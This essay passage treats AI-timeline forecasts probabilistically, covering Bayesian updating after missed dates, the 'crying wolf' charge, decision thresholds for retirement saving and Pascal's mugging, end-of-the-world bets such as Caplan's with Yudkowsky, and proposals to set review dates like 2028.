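Suppose someone is undecided between two models of AI progress and gives each a probability of 50 percent. The fast model gave AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by a certain date, and the slow model gave it 10 percent. The date passes and AGI has not arrived. The fast model had given that outcome 40 percent and the slow model had given it 90 percent, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the fast model is now

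0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The probability that the fast model is right has fallen from 50 percent to about 31 percent. It would be unreasonable to drop the model altogether, since this result had a 40 percent chance under it.

If the fast model had given 99 percent, it would have allowed only a 1 percent chance of a miss. Its probability would then fall to

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 percent. This is why 22 May 2011 should have been devastating for Camping's method. At the other extreme, a model that gave only 20 percent would fall to about 47 percent. Scott Alexander put the chance of events moving as fast as *AI 2027* at about one in five, so a quiet end to 2027 would be only slight evidence against his view. It would be stronger evidence against the group's November 2026 forecast, in which everyone's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was 2027.

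Repeated misses add up. If the fast model gives 60 percent to each of three successive periods, the slow model gives 10 percent to each, and nothing arrives in any of them, the fast model falls to

0.4³ ÷ (0.4³ + 0.9³) ≈ 0.08.

A forecaster who replaces a failed model with a similar one and a later date should therefore not reset their confidence to 50 percent. The Watch Tower Society said only that the end "could" come in 1975. Because it gave no probability, nobody could work out how much less to trust its chronology after the year passed.

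These calculations lower the probability that a forecasting model is right, not the probability that AGI will arrive. Vinge's thirty years passed without superhuman intelligence, but that does not show that it will never come. A missed date is also weaker evidence against a model if people deliberately slowed AI down, because most of the forecasts assume that they won't.

Other events can count against a model before its date arrives. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* proposes that a crash in AI investment would be a strong sign that people had been too optimistic about the technology. It would be some evidence, since investors are less likely to pull out if AI is about to do most office work. But investors can also lose money on a technology that works, for example if competition keeps prices low. A halt in METR's trend would be more direct evidence. The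 post also warns that people may not learn from a crash, citing Kurzweil's many incorrect predictions.

The public seems to update more crudely. Landau-Taylor estimates that people give an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument. If he is right, the public may abandon a sound warning simply because it is old.

### The charge of crying wolf

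The journalist Kevin Roose has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". How much this should count against the advocates depends on what they predicted. Suppose one of them had given each new system a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of twenty releases without a catastrophe would then be 82 percent (0.99²⁰). Someone who had thought this estimate was as likely to be right as the view that the systems were perfectly safe should lower their confidence in the estimate only from 50 to 45 percent. But if the advocate had given each system a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, twenty safe releases would nearly refute the claim.

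Many of the warnings also had longer deadlines. In 2023 Hinton predicted AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that prediction false before 2043. Someone can also want safety tests for a system that is probably harmless, just as a city inspects lifts that probably won't fall. A call for regulation is therefore not necessarily a prediction of harm, though critics often count such calls as failed predictions.

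Some proposals set the threshold for concern too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, said that systems trained with as few as 10²³ calculations could threaten humanity's existence if their goals were badly wrong. Meta had probably used more than that to train Llama 2, which it had released that summer for anyone to download. The proposal was not a prediction that Llama 2 would cause a disaster, but people who used the system safely might understandably take the next warning less seriously.

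The boy who cried wolf knew there was no wolf when he called out. If a lookout honestly reports a 5 percent chance of a wolf, no wolf should come about nineteen times in twenty. The villagers could fairly complain if he had said he was certain, or if no wolf had come after hundreds of such reports.

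## How to act on a date that may be wrong

How sure people need to be of a predicted date before acting on it depends on what they will lose if it is wrong. If villagers believe their lookout's estimate of a 5 percent chance of a wolf, that is reason enough to drive the sheep home for the night, which is little trouble. Slaughtering the flock to keep it from the wolf would make sense only if the wolf were almost certain to come.

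### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a woman is considering an irreversible act, such as selling her house to spend the money before the world ends. If the end comes, she has gained *g*, the value to her of the extra spending. If it doesn't, she has lost *L*, the value to her of the house less whatever she enjoyed in the meantime. The rule for giving up retirement savings applies here too. If her credence in the date is *p*, the act pays on average only if

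*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *g*).

She has to be more than 50 percent sure if the loss is as large as the gain, and more than 90 percent sure if the loss is nine times the gain.

A nearer date usually raises the threshold, because there is less time to enjoy the money. Someone who sells her house a month before the predicted end gets one month of extra spending and risks forty years of rent. Even if she valued that month as much as a year without rent, *L* would be 39 times *g*, and she would have to be 97.5 percent sure of the date. Believers have often given up the most in the last weeks before the date, when they needed to be surest.

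### A pension as an example

A 35-year-old thinks AI may make savings useless before she retires at 65. She is considering skipping her $5,000 yearly pension contribution for the next ten years and spending the money instead. If AI does make savings useless, she gains $50,000 of spending.

If she is wrong, she loses what the money would have become. At 4 percent a year above inflation, the ten payments would be worth about $60,000 when she is 45 and about $131,500 when she is 65. She will probably be poorer in retirement than she is now, so suppose each dollar is worth twice as much to her then. The missing pension is worth $263,000 to her on that scale. Subtracting the $50,000 she enjoyed leaves *L* = $213,000, and the threshold is

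213,000 ÷ (213,000 + 50,000) ≈ 0.81.

She should stop saving only if she is more than 81 percent sure she will never need the money. If a dollar were worth the same to her at both ages, the threshold would be 62 percent.

Few AI timelines give a *p* that high, because *p* is the chance that she won't need her savings, not the chance that AGI arrives. AGI could arrive and leave her alive, unemployed and in need of savings. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving before she is 65 and that, if it does, there is a 60 percent chance her savings won't matter because everyone is either dead or rich. The chance that she won't need the money is then 54 percent, below both thresholds.

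### Promises with no upper limit

Following the formula leads to absurd decisions when somebody promises a large enough reward, because *L* ÷ (*L* + *g*) shrinks towards zero as *g* grows. If heaven is worth a million times what a believer gives up, then by the formula she should sell her house for a prophet who has a one in a million chance of being right. If the reward is infinite, any chance above zero is enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an enormous reward later.

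One defence is to trust a promise less as it gets bigger, because a prophet can multiply the reward by a thousand without having any more evidence for it. Suppose a prophet promises a listener a reward worth 100 times her sacrifice, and she thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of receiving it. The expected reward is a tenth of her sacrifice, so she should refuse. If the prophet raises the reward to 100,000 times her sacrifice and she lowers her estimate of the chance to one in a million, the expected reward is still a tenth of her sacrifice, and she should still refuse.

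She has more reason to distrust a prophet who promises greater rewards for greater sacrifices. A swindler who wants people's houses will naturally say that those who give most will receive most. A sincere prophet might say it too, so the promise doesn't prove fraud. But if swindlers are five times as likely as sincere prophets to make it, hearing it should divide the odds that this prophet is sincere by five, and even a sincere prophet can be wrong about the date.

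Some people instead cap how much any reward can count, or ignore probabilities below some limit. Both rules justify refusing the mugger, but it is hard to say where to set the cap or the limit. Ignoring small probabilities also fails when they add up. The chance of dying on one short car journey is below one in a million, yet a driver who never wore a seat belt for that reason would be taking a serious risk over a lifetime. Another reply is that a rival prophet could promise the same infinite reward for keeping the house, so the two promises cancel out. That works only if the listener finds them equally believable.

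None of these defences is entirely satisfactory, but they all imply that the size of a promise can't replace evidence for it. They also don't justify dismissing warnings about AI in general. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI takes over may be badly wrong, but it is too large to raise the puzzle of Pascal's mugging, which depends on tiny probabilities.

### What waiting is worth

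Someone who hears that the world will end on Friday can wait until Saturday to decide whether to sell her house. She gives up only a few days of extra spending, and by then she will know whether the prediction was right. She gives up more by waiting for a more distant date, but waiting can still be worthwhile if the prediction implies that something observable will happen first.

Suppose a forecast says the end will come in five years, and a man gives it 60 percent. Selling his house now would gain him 10 units of enjoyment if the forecast is right and cost him 10 if it is wrong. On average he comes out ahead by

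0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

He could also wait a year for a milestone. It has a 90 percent chance of arriving by then if the forecast is right, and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. He will sell only if it arrives, and he will then have four years to enjoy the money, so the gain falls to 8. The chance that the forecast is right and the milestone arrives is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The chance that the forecast is wrong and the milestone arrives anyway is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. His average result is now

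0.54 × 8 − 0.08 × 10 = 3.52.

If he waits, he loses a year of enjoyment and has a 6 percent chance of keeping the house when he should have sold it. But waiting cuts his chance of selling by mistake from 40 percent to 8 percent, which matters more.

Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence can arrive before the sacrifice. Harold Camping's prediction offered no sign to look for before 21 May 2011, and the Xhosa could test Nongqawuse's promise only by killing all their cattle. AI forecasts are much better in this respect. *AI 2027* and its successors predict that AI will take over coding before it takes over research, so someone considering cashing in a pension can at least wait to see whether AI takes over coding.

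### Acts that might prevent the disaster

Selling a house does nothing to stop the world from ending. Repairing a computer before 2000, or working on AI safety now, might prevent the harm, so it needs a different calculation. Let *C* be the cost of the effort, which people pay whether or not the danger is real. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm it would do, and *r* the chance that the effort would prevent that harm. The effort is worthwhile if

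*prH* > *C*, so *p* > *C* ÷ (*rH*).

If a flood would do 100 times as much damage as a barrier costs, and the barrier has an even chance of holding, a town should build it when the chance of a flood is above 2 percent. The threshold is this low because ignoring a true warning would cost the town, on average, 50 times as much as the barrier. Waiting can also be a mistake, because a barrier finished after the flood is useless.

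A person can therefore reasonably work to prevent an AI catastrophe and also pay into a pension. In the examples above, she would need to be 81 percent sure before she stopped saving, but a 2 percent chance of disaster was enough to justify building the town's barrier. Skeptics who ask why people worried about AI still save for old age overlook that these people may think a catastrophe is likely enough to work against but not likely enough to stop saving.

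The low threshold can also justify terrible acts. If *H* is unlimited, the formula justifies almost anything that might help, just as it did when the reward was unlimited. People tend to overestimate *r*, which can even be negative, since warnings about superintelligence reportedly inspired some of the people who founded companies to build it. *C* has to include harm to others, which counts heavily against acts such as the attack on Sam Altman's home. There is also no good reason to think the attack made AI safer.

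### Advice for people who expect AI soon

People can save for retirement in proportion to the chance that they will need the money, rather than saving the full amount or nothing. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025) suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time one retires, and saving that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who would normally save $5,000 a year and sees a 40 percent chance of transformative AI before retirement would save 60 percent of that, or $3,000.

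He published the rule as an unpolished draft and thought the right amount was probably somewhat higher. A standard economic model also gives a higher amount. Suppose a worker would normally save 15 percent of her income, and doubling her spending is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. If she has only an even chance of needing the money, she should save about 8.1 percent, a little more than half her normal rate. She should not cut her saving all the way to half, because each remaining dollar in her pension becomes more valuable as the pension shrinks.

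A bigger problem is that the rule assumes people won't need money after transformative AI arrives. The 35-year-old above gave AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving before she retired, but put the chance of needing her savings at 46 percent. Denkenberger's rule would have her save a tenth of the normal amount, while her chance of needing the money suggests saving nearly half that amount. He does recognise that some savings would be useful after AI arrives, and that people who expect to lose their jobs to it soon may need more.

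A commenter on *Rational retirement plans* pointed out that reaching retirement with no savings is especially hard for people used to spending everything they earn. This is another reason for the 35-year-old to count each lost dollar of pension as worth more than a dollar.

Some people, including Dan Hendrycks, have avoided pensions to keep access to their money. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) argues that American retirement accounts are less restrictive than they look. It recommends the Roth 401(k), a workplace plan in which people pay tax on money before they contribute it but not on its growth. A saver can usually move the account into a Roth IRA, an individual account, and withdraw her contributions without tax or penalty. Five years after opening it, she can also withdraw the growth before the usual age of 59½ in some circumstances, such as through a fixed series of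 payments or in some cases of hardship. The accounts offer some protection in bankruptcy, and an employer may contribute to the 401(k).

These details apply only to the United States, and some of the options depend on the employer or on leaving the job. But in any country, a saver who can withdraw her money without much loss doesn't have to choose between planning for a normal retirement and planning for an early end. If AI starts to change everything in 2031, she can take the money out then.

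Some people who have changed their lives because of AI still advise others to keep saving. In an online discussion, Yanni asked people who expected AGI soon what they had changed besides their careers and donations, giving examples such as not saving, taking up smoking or no longer wearing sunscreen. An Anthropic employee who had moved across the Pacific in 2021 to join the company replied that almost none of these offered enough benefit to justify the risk, and warned that people who were "only wrong about the timing" could still have a very bad time. The employee advised saving for retirement, not smoking, and spending more time with family and friends, which is worth doing on any timeline.

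The employee also recalled hearing that many researchers at RAND, an American defence think tank, chose not to save for retirement during the Cold War. The story circulates widely among people who worry about AI, but good evidence for it is hard to find.

### Paul's advice, and those who were right to leave

Christians faced the same question within a few decades of the crucifixion. Second Thessalonians, a letter in Paul's name that many scholars doubt he wrote, tells its readers not to be alarmed by claims that the day of the Lord has already come. It then says that some of them have stopped working and become busybodies, and orders them to work quietly and earn their own food. The letter doesn't say they stopped because they expected the end, but readers have often made that connection because the two subjects are so close together.

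The advice to keep working is good whether or not the end is near. A weaver who works until Christ returns loses some leisure, while one who stops and turns out to be wrong has to depend on other people for food. The writer reminds readers that he worked night and day among them to avoid being a burden. He does not ask them to give up their belief or to consider Christ's return less likely.

People who favour bolder action reply that some who risked everything on a great change were right. Muhammad's early followers left their homes in Mecca for Medina in 622, and about eight years later they took Mecca. In 1943, American physicists left universities for a secret laboratory in New Mexico to build a weapon that might not have worked. If both groups had followed the advice to keep their ordinary jobs, they would have missed the most important work of their lives.

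Examples like these have the benefit of hindsight, and they differ from spending a pension. The physicists were helping to bring about the change they expected, so a fairly low chance of success could justify the work. Most of them could also have gone back to teaching if the bomb had failed. The examples support taking a risky job more than they support giving up savings. Savings also make such a job easier to take, because a researcher with a year's wages in the bank can afford to join a project that may collapse.

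### Bets on the end of the world

People's willingness to bet on a forecast should show how firmly they believe it, but someone who predicts the end of the world can't gain from an ordinary bet on it. She loses money if she is wrong, and nobody is left to pay her if she is right. We therefore can't tell from her refusal to bet how firmly she believes her prediction.

The solution is for the doubter to pay first. In one such bet, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 (*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, 2017). Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human aims has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. To avoid arguments, Caplan wins outright if any biological humans are still alive on the earth's surface then. The payment experiment with Camping's followers relied on the same principle.

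A bet like this is really a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Doubling $100 in thirteen years takes a return of about 5.5 percent a year, and Caplan therefore described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. Suppose someone in Yudkowsky's position could earn a yearly return of *i* above inflation over *n* years. Taking the $100 is worthwhile if

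*p* > 1 − (1 + *i*)ⁿ ÷ 2.

With a 3 percent return over thirteen years, *p* has to be above about 27 percent. The bet is therefore evidence that Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 fairly likely, but not that he was nearly certain. The evidence is weak, because $100 is a small sum and he may have had other reasons for betting. The terms required Caplan to say that Yudkowsky strongly preferred that the world survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

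In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Because the money doubles in less than four years, Colbourn is in effect paying at least 19 percent interest a year. If he can earn a 3 percent return, the bet is worthwhile only if he thinks the world has about a 44 percent or greater chance of ending by the deadline. An ordinary loan would usually be cheaper. Someone who accepts these terms may be unable to get a loan, or may want to show publicly that he is serious.

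Colbourn wanted the publicity. In 2024 he had made a larger bet, in which his opponent gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI. Colbourn or his heirs owe twice that, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. He said that a major reason for the bet was to show how seriously he took the danger, and that the money would do more good in 2024 than later. Because he was partly investing in prevention, the terms are an imprecise measure of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

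A doubter who pays in advance also risks not being repaid, because someone who expects the world to end may have nothing left when it doesn't. The borrower could guarantee repayment by locking away $200 at the start, but then she would have $100 less to spend than if she had never bet. Colbourn looked for ways to secure larger bets against a house, but understood that a court would probably not enforce the contract. For now, these bets depend on trust, which is one reason the sums are small.

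Caplan says people worried about AI would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years if they took their own view seriously, and that he has never met one who was doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is 95 percent sure of doom by a known date, but a poor one to someone who puts the chance at 20 percent, because she would have to repay the debt in four cases out of five.

Bets are easier to settle if they concern changes that people would survive. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the economy changes dramatically enough in at least one year, and one test is a fourfold rise in world output. Both men can expect to be alive to settle the bet, although Caplan himself judges whether it is plausible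 that Karnofsky has won.

### Should people reconsider in 2028?

A bet forces someone to look back on a set day and admit who was right. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a writer known as Val suggested that people worried about AI together pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today". Val meant the post as a collective "stop loss order", like an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if its price falls too far.

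Val thought that talk of AI doom resembled a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. AGI would always seem to be just around the corner, and people would never notice that it had seemed so for years. Val suspected that some of the dread came from old emotional pain, and thought that two decades of frightening people into action had worn many of them out. Val argued that alarm helps people escape a sudden danger, such as a house fire, but not one that develops over decades.

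The emotional explanation is hard to test, as Val admitted, and a frightened person can still be right about AI. But the proposal to set a date in advance doesn't depend on that explanation. Someone who has left university or stopped saving has a motive to explain away a quiet year, so it is easier to agree on a fair test beforehand.

The main objection was that 2028 was too early. One commenter wrote that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI most likely between 2032 and 2037, so a quiet 2028 would be consistent with about 80 percent of registered predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines were shorter than most, replied that he then put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 50 percent. Another commenter, whose median was between 2030 and 2032, said that in 2028 it would probably feel as if only a few years were left. Val accepted that choosing a date for everyone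 was much trickier than the post had assumed.

Most of these people would learn very little from reaching 2028 without AGI. If someone thinks two models are equally likely, and the faster one gives AGI a 15 percent chance by the end of 2027 while the slower one gives it 3 percent, the absence of AGI by then lowers the probability of the faster model only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. If the same models give 70 percent and 15 percent by the end of 2037, the absence of AGI by that date lowers it to about 26 percent. A date in the middle or late 2030s would be a much better test for this person than 2028.

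The objection was right in 2025, but it no longer applies to everyone. The start of 2028 will be a fair time to check the AI Futures group's November 2026 forecast, and readers who knew only the title of *AI 2027* would also have good reason to reconsider then. One commenter argued that if 2028 looks normal, people whose fears came from the most widely shared forecasts should at least reconsider how they choose what to trust.

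Val worried that a distant review date would leave people in needless distress for a decade, and that they would find new excuses when the date came. Earlier checks would help, and commenters suggested watching whether companies commit to much larger computing sites in 2027 and 2028 and whether their revenues keep growing. One commenter expected the growth of computing power to slow substantially by about 2030 if transformative AI had not arrived, so they thought 2032 or 2034 was a more reasonable date than 2028.

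A fair review date has to come from the forecaster's own probabilities. It should fall when she expects the event to have happened but a skeptic does not, and she should write it down while both outcomes still seem possible. She also needs to define the event precisely. By late 2026, AI had changed enough that few people would say things felt the same as in mid-2025, so Val's condition might never be met even if AGI is fifty years away. A named milestone, judged by someone who doesn't share the forecast, would be much harder to argue about.

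She should also decide in advance which excuses will count. Val foresaw that if *AI 2027* proved wrong, people could say that its warning had changed the outcome. That might be true if governments had limited the training of new systems, so the agreement should say what kind of limit would postpone the review. The review should cover only the claims that the passing of the date can test. As another commenter pointed out, an uneventful 2028 would be evidence that superintelligence will take longer, but not that it will be safe.

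Finally, the date needs to come with a decision about what to do if it passes, because people can become less confident in a date without changing what they do. Someone who has stopped saving might write that if, by the end of 2030, no leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI, she will start paying into a pension again in January 2031. She can leave the note with a friend, who can remind her of it if she finds a reason to wait another year.
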